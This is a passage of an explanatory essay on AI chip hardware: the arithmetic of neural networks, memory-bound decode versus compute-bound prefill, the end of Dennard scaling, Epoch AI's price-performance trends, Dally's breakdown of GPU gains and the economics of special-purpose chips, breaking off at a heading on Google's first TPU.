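# Neuromorphic and analogue AI chips, and whether the growth of AI computing power will last

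## What AI chips do and how their progress is measured

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other modern AI. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company NVIDIA, which began as hardware for video games, and the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own data centres. Nearly all AI chips in commercial use are digital, meaning they represent numbers as patterns of zeros and ones. For decades researchers have also worked on analogue chips, which compute with continuous physical quantities such as electric currents, and on neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of the brain.

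AI forecasters often assume that the computing power available for training and running models will keep growing at its recent pace. That growth comes from both more chips and better ones. Whether chips can keep improving, and whether a different kind could take over if progress in digital chips slows, depends on which operations use most of a chip's time and energy.

### The arithmetic of a neural network

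A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer holds a table (a matrix) of learned numbers called weights, and multiplies the incoming list (a vector) by that matrix. There are other steps in between, but these multiplications make up most of the computation. In *All About Rooflines*, part of *How To Scale Your Model*, Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a deep learning model "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

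Take a tiny layer with three inputs and two outputs. Its weights are 2, 0, 1 in the top row and 1, 3, −1 in the bottom row, and the input is 4, 1, 2. The outputs are:

- 2×4 + 0×1 + 1×2 = 10
- 1×4 + 3×1 − 1×2 = 5

Each term takes one multiply-accumulate (MAC), in which the chip multiplies a weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum. This layer takes six MACs, for which the chip must read six weights. Chip makers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, so six MACs count as twelve operations.

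If another input vector arrives at the same moment, the work doubles to twelve MACs, but the chip still reads only six weights because it can use each one twice. The amount of arithmetic per byte of data read, which engineers call arithmetic intensity, therefore depends on how many inputs share one reading of the weights. Much of the design of AI hardware depends on this ratio.

### Training, prefill and decode

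Developers train a network by feeding it examples, comparing its outputs with the right answers, and working backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change. For a language model, the examples are text cut into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and the task is to predict the next token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. Patel and Singh (2026) use this rule in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* to estimate that Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A single B200, a recent NVIDIA GPU, would need almost 90 years to do this at its peak speed, so developers train on thousands of chips at once.

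Running the finished model, called inference, leaves the weights fixed and takes about two operations per weight per token. It has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the user's input together. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. *HyPAIC* (2026), a proposal for a personal AI computer, describes prefill as multiplying matrices by matrices and decode as multiplying matrices by vectors.

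Patel and Singh's figures can be used to estimate how long a B200 takes to run Llama 3 70B. With 16 bits per weight, the model fills 140 gigabytes. The chip can read 8 terabytes per second from its memory and perform about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. To produce one token for one user, it needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and about 0.06 milliseconds for the multiplications. The arithmetic units are idle for nearly the whole step, so faster arithmetic would not help. To process a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip still needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights, but the multiplications take about 62 milliseconds. Engineers therefore call decode memory-bound and prefill compute-bound. Training resembles prefill because it also handles many tokens at once.

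This follows from the roofline model, in which a chip's achievable speed is the smaller of two limits. The first is its peak operations per second. The second is its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can read per second) multiplied by the task's arithmetic intensity (the operations performed per byte read). On the B200, the two limits are equal when roughly 280 tokens share one reading of the weights. Austin and colleagues get similar break-even points for other chips, about 240 tokens for Google's TPU v5e and 298 for NVIDIA's H100.

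Operators group users into batches, and in simulations in *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, large batches push decode towards being compute-bound. But serving 280 users at once is difficult because each conversation has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the chip keeps to avoid recomputing them and reads back at every step. For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 1.3 gigabytes at 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes at 128,000. A B200 with the model loaded has about 52 gigabytes to spare, enough for about 40 of the shorter conversations. Spreading the model over several chips makes room for more users, but it also means more caches to read.

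The rule also has exceptions in prefill. In the *SPAD* simulations, very short prompts allow too little reuse of the weights, and very long ones put extra pressure on memory. The gap between prefill and decode is still typically wide. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for AI, reports that decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill for Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

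Chip makers now build for this difference. In April 2026 Google announced one TPU for training and another for serving users. According to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the training chip, TPU 8t, has more computing throughput, and the serving chip, TPU 8i, has more memory bandwidth. The specifications in Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026) imply that the training chip can do about 1,930 four-bit operations for each byte it reads, and the serving chip about 1,170. In August 2026 NVIDIA put into full production a serving system in which its Rubin GPUs process the context and Groq 3 chips speed up decode. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* reports that a Groq 3 chip holds only 500 megabytes, compared with Rubin's 288 gigabytes, but reads them at 150 terabytes per second, compared with Rubin's 22.

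### Separate memory and shrinking transistors

The wait for memory comes from a design much older than AI. In a von Neumann computer, processor and memory are separate, and both instructions and data travel between them over a shared connection. AI chips shorten the wait with stacks of fast memory right beside the processor and smaller, faster memory on the processor itself. A large model's weights must still be moved to the processor, which takes energy as well as time. By Patel and Singh's figures, a read from off-chip memory takes hundreds of times the energy of an arithmetic operation.

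Ma and Patterson (2026) calculate in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

Much of the speed of a chip's arithmetic comes from shrinking the transistor, the tiny switch used to build digital logic. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. This observation is called Moore's law. It originally referred to chips with the lowest cost per component, so it implied that transistors would become cheaper as well as more numerous.

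The promise of cheaper transistors was the first to fail. In the essay *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), Constantin dates the end of falling transistor costs to 2011 and the 28-nanometre process node (a generation of chip manufacturing), with costs rising afterwards. The market analyst Ben Bajarin, in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026), instead sees a long plateau, with a clear rise only at the newest nodes. Constantin's numbers come from a consultancy and Bajarin's from his own analysis, so the exact path is uncertain. In both accounts, new nodes no longer bring the steep fall in transistor prices that computer buyers once took for granted.

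In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lowers the voltage in the same proportion. The transistor takes up half the area and switches faster, so the chip's clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. The power it draws is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half, of its former level. Because power and area both halve, the heat per square millimetre stays the same. As long as Dennard scaling held, each generation of chips could have twice the transistors and a faster clock without running hotter.

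Until around 2005, chip voltages fell in step with transistor size. They stopped because transistors leak current when they should be off, and the leakage grows steeply as designers lower the voltage at which the transistors switch. Heat then became the limit. Clock frequencies reached 3 to 4 gigahertz in the early 2000s and have hardly moved since (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026, *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*). Designers used the additional transistors for more processing units working in parallel. This suits neural networks unusually well, because a chip can compute the many outputs of a matrix multiplication at the same time.

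### Performance per dollar, per watt, and in practice

Most claims about progress in AI chips concern two ratios. Performance per dollar is a chip's peak operations per second divided by its price. Performance per watt is a chip's operations per second divided by the power it draws, often expressed in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). Since a watt is one joule per second, TOPS/W also gives the trillions of operations a chip performs per joule of energy.

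Neither ratio means much without the number format. A chip usually handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 4-bit numbers faster still. According to Patel and Singh, NVIDIA's H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, costs $25,000 to $30,000 and has a power limit of 700 watts. That works out to 33 to 40 billion operations per second per dollar, and 1.4 TOPS/W. Katti and colleagues, comparing the same chip with neuromorphic ones, give 5.65 TOPS/W. Both are correct theoretical peaks, but the higher one uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and assumes structured sparsity, which doubles it again if two of every four weights are zero and the chip can skip them. A comparison that ignores these differences can be wrong by a factor of four.

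In practice, chips also run below their peak performance. Austin and colleagues report that the H100 usually reaches 80 to 85% of its peak on large matrix multiplications, and TPUs about 95%. On attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, Patel and Singh report that one well-optimised program reached only about 35% of the H100's peak. The single-user decode step described above would use less than 0.5% of a B200's peak.

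Software can matter as much as the chip. The MI300X, a GPU from NVIDIA's rival AMD, has an advertised 16-bit peak of 1,307 trillion operations per second and a price of $15,000 to $20,000. At that peak, it would offer about twice the H100's performance per dollar. But it reached only about 620 trillion in an independent test cited by Patel and Singh, who attribute the shortfall to AMD's less mature software. If the H100 achieves its usual 80 to 85% of peak, the MI300X offers only about a fifth more performance per dollar.

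For these reasons Ma and Patterson want designers to judge chips by realistic performance relative to the system's average power and the total cost of owning and running it. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, add that performance per watt depends on batch size, input length, number format and whether the power figure covers the whole machine or only the processor. Vendors' claims seldom meet that standard. Google advertises up to 2.7 times the performance per dollar of its previous TPU for training on TPU 8t, and up to 1.8 times for serving on TPU 8i. "Up to" means that these figures describe favourable cases, and even then the gain differs considerably between training and serving. Peak figures assume that data always arrives on time, but they remain useful for long-run trends because manufacturers have published them for many years.

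### Amdahl's law

A new component rarely speeds up everything a computer does. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole. If a fraction *f* of the running time becomes *A* times faster, the whole becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*A*).

Suppose a new chip does half the work 10 times faster. Then *f* is 0.5, *A* is 10, and the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even an infinitely fast chip would only double the speed, because the other half would take as long as before. If the chip could do 90% of the work, the same tenfold gain would make the whole task 5.3 times faster. The formula also holds for energy, with *f* as the share of energy that the new component affects. This matters for unconventional chips because their designers often report very large gains on one operation. Xu and colleagues point out that if only part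 of a model runs on analogue hardware, the remaining digital work and the conversion of signals can still dominate the total.

### Digital, analogue and neuromorphic chips

A digital accelerator, such as a GPU or TPU, does neural network arithmetic with exact binary logic. It gives repeatable results and can run almost any network, but it has to move the weights from memory to its arithmetic units.

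Analogue in-memory computing keeps the weights in memory and does the multiplication there, for instance by applying a voltage to drive a current through a cell whose conductance represents the weight. This avoids much of the data traffic, but it introduces noise and requires converters between analogue and digital signals.

A neuromorphic chip is modelled on features of the brain. It usually has many small cores, each with its own memory, that work only when a signal arrives. Most of these chips are designed to run spiking neural networks, whose units send brief all-or-nothing signals over time instead of passing on a number at every step.

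The analogue and neuromorphic categories partly overlap. BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg University, belongs to both because it imitates neurons with analogue circuits. Intel's Loihi 2 is neuromorphic but fully digital. IBM's HERMES uses analogue memory to multiply matrices for ordinary, non-spiking neural networks, but Katti and colleagues still count it as neuromorphic. Researchers use these labels so loosely that it is hard to tell from a chip's label how it works.

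Three questions matter for forecasts of AI computing power. What drives the design of AI chips, and how much of it does spending on AI explain? How useful are analogue and neuromorphic chips for the work AI companies need done? Under what conditions could AI hardware follow its own improvement curve, one that progress shared with other chips does not explain?

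## How fast AI chips have improved and what produced the gains

From 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year, according to a 2026 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At that rate, the performance a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives the same rate. It also shows that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so most of that growth came from using more chips and training for longer.

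### How Epoch measures performance per dollar

For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides it by what the buyers paid:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip *i* × units of chip *i* sold) / Σ (price of chip *i* × units of chip *i* sold)

The sums cover 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Chips that account for more spending affect the result more, so NVIDIA's GPUs dominate it. The institute then fits an exponential trend to the 12 quarterly values, in constant 2025 dollars.

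"Performance" here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each has half as many bits, so its score stays the same. A narrower number format raises the score only if it makes the chip more than proportionally faster. The 49% figure therefore leaves out a benefit to developers, who can get up to four times as many operations from the same chip by moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers.

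The growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the money went to the H100 and the similar H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, which made up about four-fifths of the tracked spending by the end of 2025. Price-performance changes little between new generations. The H100's rose by only about a quarter over the three years, because of price cuts and inflation. The 12 quarters cover little more than one change of generation, so they are weak evidence of a trend. The estimated rate also depends on the method, and using only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

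The performance figures are also theoretical peaks, and the prices are not fully comparable. NVIDIA's prices include its profit margin. Google and Amazon build chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. This helps explain why Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's GB300, a recent Blackwell chip. A shift in sales towards Google and Amazon could therefore look like technical progress, but it does not seem to explain the gains here, because the NVIDIA chips listed separately in the data improved by about 46% a year between the first and last quarters.

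A comparison over a longer period gives the same rate. The GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did at its launch in 2016, and has about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times higher, which is a gain of 49% a year over nine years. The match deserves little weight, because this rate comes from only two chips, while the earlier one is an average of all purchases.

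Energy efficiency has improved a little more slowly. Rahman (2024) found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the performance per watt of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled about every two years. The most recent NVIDIA generations may have improved more slowly than that. According to gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a second-hand account of work by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, 8-bit performance per watt rose 47% from Hopper (the H100's generation) to Blackwell and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. If generations are two years apart, these gains are about 21% and 35% a year.

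### NVIDIA's own split of the gains

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, gave the best-known breakdown of what produced the improvement. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) explains a 1,000-fold rise in the peak inference performance of a single GPU over ten years. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to Blackwell, for a 5,000-fold rise over 12 years. Both comparisons start from the K20X, a 2012 GPU.

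| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions (matrix circuits) | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Better process nodes | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 2× |
| Larger die area | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Changes in number format contributed most to the gains. Dally explained why in a lecture in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Halving the number of bits, from 32 to 16 or from 16 to 8, cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. Measurements that Dally cites for an older chip manufacturing process agree with this. A 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit one takes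 0.2.

The second factor is the energy overhead of each instruction. Before calculating, a GPU has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers, which together take about 30 picojoules. A single multiply-accumulate takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead was 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. In 2017 NVIDIA introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply two small matrices in response to one instruction. Each instruction then covers 128 operations, and by Dally's figures the overhead fell to 22% of the energy of the arithmetic. In current GPUs it is about 11%, so there is little left to gain by reducing it further.

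The 5,000-fold gain is partly a result of measuring from the K20X, which NVIDIA designed for graphics and scientific computing. Those uses need wide numbers, so some of the gain came from adapting a general-purpose design to neural networks. Dally also has an interest in crediting his company's designers rather than the manufacturers that make its chips. But the change from the P100 to its successor, the V100, supports his main point. Both use the same 16 nm node, yet peak 16-bit performance rose from 21 to 125 trillion operations per second when NVIDIA added the matrix circuits.

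Dally's split does not list power separately, although higher power contributed to the gain. Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in performance, which means that power per GPU rose about fourfold. The split is also only a rough guide. Excluding the larger die area, its factors multiply to 2,400, almost twice the stated gain in efficiency, so some of what Dally credits to formats, instructions or process nodes probably depended on higher power.

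The table's two columns show that the most recent gains, from the H100 to the B200, came from formats (a factor of 2), die area (another 2) and the process node (1.2). Complex instructions contributed nothing. Each Blackwell GPU consists of two dies (pieces of silicon), both as large as the manufacturing equipment allows. Dally joked in the Singapore lecture that selling them as one GPU was cheating a little.

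The GB200, which uses Blackwell GPUs, offers 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. A Blackwell GPU has 2.3 to 2.5 times the H100's peak performance in the same number format, so buyers paid only about 30 to 40% more for twice as much silicon. Some of the recent gain per dollar must come from NVIDIA's pricing, which depends on demand and competition as well as engineering.

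### The accelerator wall

Dally credits better process nodes with only 3× out of 5,000×. Other researchers have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about specialised chips. In 2019 Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, proposed a measure called chip specialization return:

chip specialization return = total gain / gain expected from the chip's physical properties alone

A model built from the datasheets of 2,613 processors predicts how much a chip should gain from its process node, size, clock frequency and power. Dividing the chip's total gain by this prediction gives the contribution of better design and software.

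For most of the applications studied, little of the gain remained after accounting for better transistors. Chips for mining Bitcoin improved 510-fold in performance per unit of area, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a return of 1.7. GPUs improved up to 16-fold at running video games, with a return between 1.0 and 1.6. Neural networks did better on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture, where the return rose as much as sixfold in a few years. But the fastest of these designs gained by using more of the chip, and their return did not improve.

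Fuchs and Wentzlaff differ from Dally largely in how they attribute the gains. Dally measures the contribution of process nodes by performance per watt. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also credit them with the additional transistors that let a designer put more arithmetic units side by side. The gain from running a thousand units in parallel therefore counts as design under Dally's method, but mostly as manufacturing under theirs. Their method seems to me more useful for forecasting, because it shows what would be lost if transistors stopped shrinking.

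Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that gains from specialisation jump when an application moves to a new kind of chip, then level off. There are only so many ways to map a fixed calculation onto a fixed number of transistors, and designers can use each improvement only once. They argued that specialised chips will therefore stop improving soon after transistors do, a limit they called the accelerator wall. Assuming 5 nm would be the last process node, they projected that performance would improve by a further 2.1 to 3.4 times for neural networks on FPGAs and 1.4 to 2.5 times for graphics on GPUs.

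This forecast has not held up well for AI chips. Manufacturers went on to 3 nm, so the assumption about the last node was wrong. Even at 5 nm, the H100's peak rate of bit-operations per second is about eight times the V100's, and the gain is larger if one counts the benefit of narrower formats. The comparison is not quite fair, because the projections were for different chips and for measured performance rather than theoretical peaks. The two researchers had also warned that neural networks were harder to predict than older applications, and they noted on the blog Computer Architecture Today that returns in deep learning were still rising. Their explanation of why returns level off is separate from the forecast, and it fits the later history of GPUs better.

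### How much a new process node adds

*Defying Moore*, an article in the journal *Communications of the ACM*, estimates how much smaller transistors alone speed up neural networks. Its model extends Amdahl's law to three kinds of operation: compute-heavy ones, limited by arithmetic; bandwidth-heavy ones, limited by memory; and latency-heavy ones, which are too small or irregular to keep either busy. If they take up fractions *r*c, *r*b and *r*l of the running time, and become faster by factors of *s*c, *s*b and *s*l, the overall speedup is

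1 / (*r*c/*s*c + *r*b/*s*b + *r*l/*s*l).

Consider a move from 12 nm to 3 nm with a die of the same size. About 6.7 times as much arithmetic hardware fits on the chip, and it can run about 2.2 times as fast, so *s*c is 14.5. Memory bandwidth does not depend on the processor's node, so *s*b is 1. Latency-heavy operations benefit only weakly from a larger number of transistors. If their speedup is the square root of the gain in density, *s*l is 2.6. For language models the article assumes that 64% of the time goes to compute-heavy operations and 10% to latency-heavy ones, leaving 26% for memory:

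1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Under the traditional reading of Moore's law, three generations of doubling would give a factor of 8. The model gives a lower figure, mostly because of memory, and even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise it only to about 3.3. For a move from 7 nm to 3 nm, the model gives a factor of 1.45.

The model's predictions matched measurements on real GPUs fairly well. For the step from the V100 to the A100, it predicted a 2.3-fold speedup for the language model BERT, close to the measured 2.1. It overestimated the speedup for a recommendation system, predicting 1.8 compared with a measured 1.2.

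The ceiling of 2.9 holds only for workloads that spend at most 64% of their time on arithmetic. The article bases that share on BERT, which is much smaller than today's language models. Training and prefill can be more compute-bound. If arithmetic took 90% of the time and memory 10%, the same formula would give 6.2. A new node would barely speed up single-user decode, which is memory-bound. The factor of 14.5 is also optimistic. By the article's own scaling table, a 3 nm transistor draws 43% as much power as a 12 nm one, so 6.7 times as many transistors would need nearly three times the power.

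*Defying Moore* also examines how much better design can improve chips made on an old node. In simulations, a 12 nm chip called Galileo ran a standard set of AI benchmarks 2.5 times as fast as the 7 nm A100 in inference and 2.2 times as fast in training. A larger version was 1.4 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 in inference and 1.1 times as fast in training. These results compare a simulated chip with real ones, and the simulated chip had only 40% as much memory. The larger version was also slower than the H100 at training BERT, where the H100 benefited from 8-bit numbers. The simulations make it plausible that GPU designs could be improved on, but they cannot show that a company could build and sell such a chip, or that it would handle current language models equally well.

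### Whether digital AI chips already have their own rate of improvement

Dally's figures give a rough test of whether AI chips have improved faster than their transistors. The table below lists the peak performance figures from his chart, after halving those that assume sparsity and multiplying each by the bit width of its numbers, as in Epoch's measure.

| GPU | Year | Process node | Peak in Dally's chart (trillion operations per second) | Number format | Adjusted peak (trillion bit-operations per second) |
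|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 28 nm | 3.9 | 32-bit | 126 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 21 | 16-bit | 339 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 nm | 125 | 16-bit | 2,000 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 1,248 | 8-bit, sparse | 4,990 |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm | 4,000 | 8-bit, sparse | 16,000 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4 nm | 20,000 | 4-bit, sparse | 40,000 |

After these adjustments, the 5,000-fold gain shrinks to about 320-fold. The step from the P100 to the V100 alone contributed nearly a factor of six, without a new process node.

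From the V100 to the B200, the adjusted peak rose another 20-fold. According to the scaling table in *Defying Moore*, transistors at 5 nm take up about a fifth of the area they need at 16 nm. If Blackwell's 4 nm process is treated as 5 nm, the B200's two dies have room for roughly ten times as many transistors as the V100's single die. Faster switching could account for the remaining factor of two. So apart from narrower numbers and sparsity, NVIDIA's designers seem to have got little more out of each transistor since 2017 than better manufacturing would explain. Maintaining performance per transistor on ever larger chips is an achievement, but it does not add a separate rate of improvement.

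The 37-fold gain per dollar from the P100 to the GB300 looks similar. By the same scaling table, moving from 16 nm to 5 nm made transistors about 2.2 times cheaper and up to 2.5 times faster, together a factor of about 5.5. The remaining factor of nearly seven is close to the jump that came with matrix circuits. The calculation leaves out profit margins, memory and packaging, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that the equal rates for 2016–2025 and 2023–2025 had different causes, since the shorter period includes neither the introduction of matrix circuits nor a large change of node.

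AI chips have improved much faster than their transistors, but mainly through a few large steps. NVIDIA could introduce matrix circuits only once, and number formats that have shrunk from 32 bits to 4 can be halved only a few more times. Anyone who extends the 49% trend assumes either that chip makers will find more steps of this size or that they can keep adding silicon and power at prices buyers will accept.

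However, peak figures may hide some progress that is specific to AI. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used this index and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents per unit of peak performance therefore rose by about 77%. If this continued for several years, it would be better evidence of a separate rate of improvement for AI chips than the peak figures provide. One year is too short to distinguish it from another one-off gain, this time in memory and networking.

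## Whether demand for AI explains how its chips are designed

Five companies plan to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. Much of this money goes to NVIDIA. Its data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion in the three months to July 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier (NVIDIA, 2026).

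Demand for AI may have less influence on how AI chips are designed than the money at stake would suggest, because there are at least three other explanations for the design of today's chips. If demand did determine design, forecasters could expect further spending to produce whatever chips AI companies need, including analogue or neuromorphic ones if digital chips stop improving.

### Four explanations

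The demand explanation is that companies direct their research towards the largest market, which economists call induced innovation. John Hicks proposed an early version in 1932, when he argued that firms look for inventions that save on whichever input has become expensive. If demand is the main cause, chip makers should add features for AI after AI sales become large, and design for the tasks on which customers spend most.

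Another explanation is that chips became specialised because progress in transistors slowed. While ordinary processors (CPUs) improved quickly, a company had little reason to design a specialised chip, because the next CPU would soon catch up. Once CPUs began improving more slowly, specialisation became one of the few ways left to get more performance. NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026) explains the company's success this way, citing the slowing of Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling. If this explanation is right, specialised chips should also have spread in fields unrelated to AI.

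Software and algorithms may also keep the design from changing. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers develop algorithms that run well on GPUs, and chip makers then optimise their next chips for those algorithms. The expected result would be many variations on the same kind of chip and few buyers for chips that need different algorithms.

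Finally, companies can only build what their suppliers can make. AI chips need advanced transistors, high-bandwidth memory (the stacks of fast memory beside the processor) and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Data centres also need power. If shortages influence chip design the most, we would expect designers to favour chips that use less of whatever is scarce, even if another design would be faster.

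These explanations are compatible, and most decisions involve several of them. A simple economic model helps show how market size and the progress of general-purpose chips interact.

### When a special-purpose chip pays

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, compare two ways of spending the same money. A buyer can get one special-purpose chip, or a series of general-purpose chips, each better than the one before. The special chip starts out *S* times as fast but does not improve. The general chip improves at an annual rate λ, so after *t* years it is e^(*rt*) times as fast as at the start, where *r* = ln(1 + λ). Over *T* years, the special chip does at least as much work if

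*S* × *T* ≥ ∫₀ᵀ e^(*rt*) d*t*.

Solving the integral and dividing by *T* gives

*S* ≥ (e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*).

Here *T* is the time for which the price of one special chip would keep the buyer supplied with general ones. Thompson and Spanuth assume that buyers replace a general chip every four years, and that either chip costs $50 to manufacture. Design and other fixed costs add another $50 to each general chip. The special chip has a one-off design cost of $30 million, shared among the *N* units sold. If both sellers add the same percentage for profit, then

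*T* = 4 × (50 + 30,000,000/*N*) / 100.

Suppose the special chip is twice as fast and general chips improve by 48% a year. The inequality then holds only if *T* is at most 3.2 years, so the special chip can cost at most 80% as much as a general chip, or $80. Each special chip costs $50 to manufacture, which leaves $30 towards the $30 million design cost, so it takes a million sales to recover that cost.

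According to US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates used by Thompson and Spanuth, the performance per dollar of general processors rose 48% a year in 2000–2004, but only 8% a year in 2008–2013.

| Speed-up of the special chip | Break-even sales if general chips improve 48% a year | Break-even sales if they improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 |

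After improvements in CPUs slowed, a twofold advantage therefore helped a chip's makers about as much as a hundredfold advantage would have before.

But the size of the slowdown is uncertain. On a standard processor benchmark that Thompson and Spanuth also cite, performance rose 22% a year after 2005. At that rate, a chip with a twofold speed-up would need about 280,000 sales to break even. The figures for large speed-ups are also hard to take literally. The break-even volume of 15,000 in the table's bottom row comes from comparing the two options over about 84 years, far longer than anyone would keep a chip.

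New hardware also needs new software. Thompson and Spanuth estimate a cost of $11 per line of code, so moving a program of 100,000 lines would add about $1 million to the fixed cost, and rewriting the 45 million lines of Microsoft Office would add about $500 million. This cost discourages users from switching to a specialized chip or back again, so those who have adapted their software to one are likely to stay with it.

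### The same calculation for AI chips today

For a company that wants to compete with NVIDIA, the GPU is now the equivalent of the general-purpose chip. The performance per dollar of AI chips has been growing about 49% a year, almost exactly the rate for CPUs in 2000–2004, so such a company faces the harder case in the table.

But a data-centre chip costs far more than $50 to make. Hooker put the cost of developing a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million in 2020, and designs for the newest process nodes have since become much more expensive. The break-even volume depends on the ratio of design cost to manufacturing cost, which is 600,000 in Thompson and Spanuth's example. The ratio would be 100,000 for a chip that cost $500 million to design and $5,000 to make, which are round numbers for illustration. With GPUs improving 49% a year, such a chip would break even after about 174,000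 sales if it gave a twofold speed-up, and after about 28,000 if it gave a tenfold one. If the design cost $1 billion, both volumes would double.

NVIDIA's profits make the challenge easier. The company's gross margin was 71.1% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), so its prices were on average about 3.5 times its production costs. If a cloud company could get its own chip at cost, it would need only about 58,000 units for a twofold speed-up to pay. The true figure would be higher because the cloud company's manufacturing partners also charge a margin.

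The largest buyers easily exceed these volumes. Epoch AI's spending and price estimates imply that NVIDIA sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's chips added as much computing power as 976,000 H100s and Amazon's as much as 221,000, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. A start-up without a large customer is in a much weaker position.

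High sales volume does not make a specialised chip worth buying if its speed-up is too small. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, a specialised chip with unlimited sales still costs half as much as a general one. With GPUs improving 49% a year, the specialised chip must be more than 1.5 times as fast to be worth buying. Accounting for NVIDIA's margin, the minimum is still about 1.3.

The comparison between GPUs and the CPUs of 2000 is loose in several ways. A CPU maker had to serve every kind of software, so it could not redesign its chip around a rival's speciality. NVIDIA can do this because AI is now its main business, and its next GPU may include a challenger's best ideas. The model also assumes that the special chip never changes, but real challengers release new generations. These benefit from better manufacturing, though the challenger must pay for a new design each time. *S* must also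 be the speed-up on the customer's whole workload. By Amdahl's law, a chip that does one operation 100 times faster may fall well short of even the overall speed-up of 1.5 it needs.

### Google's first TPU

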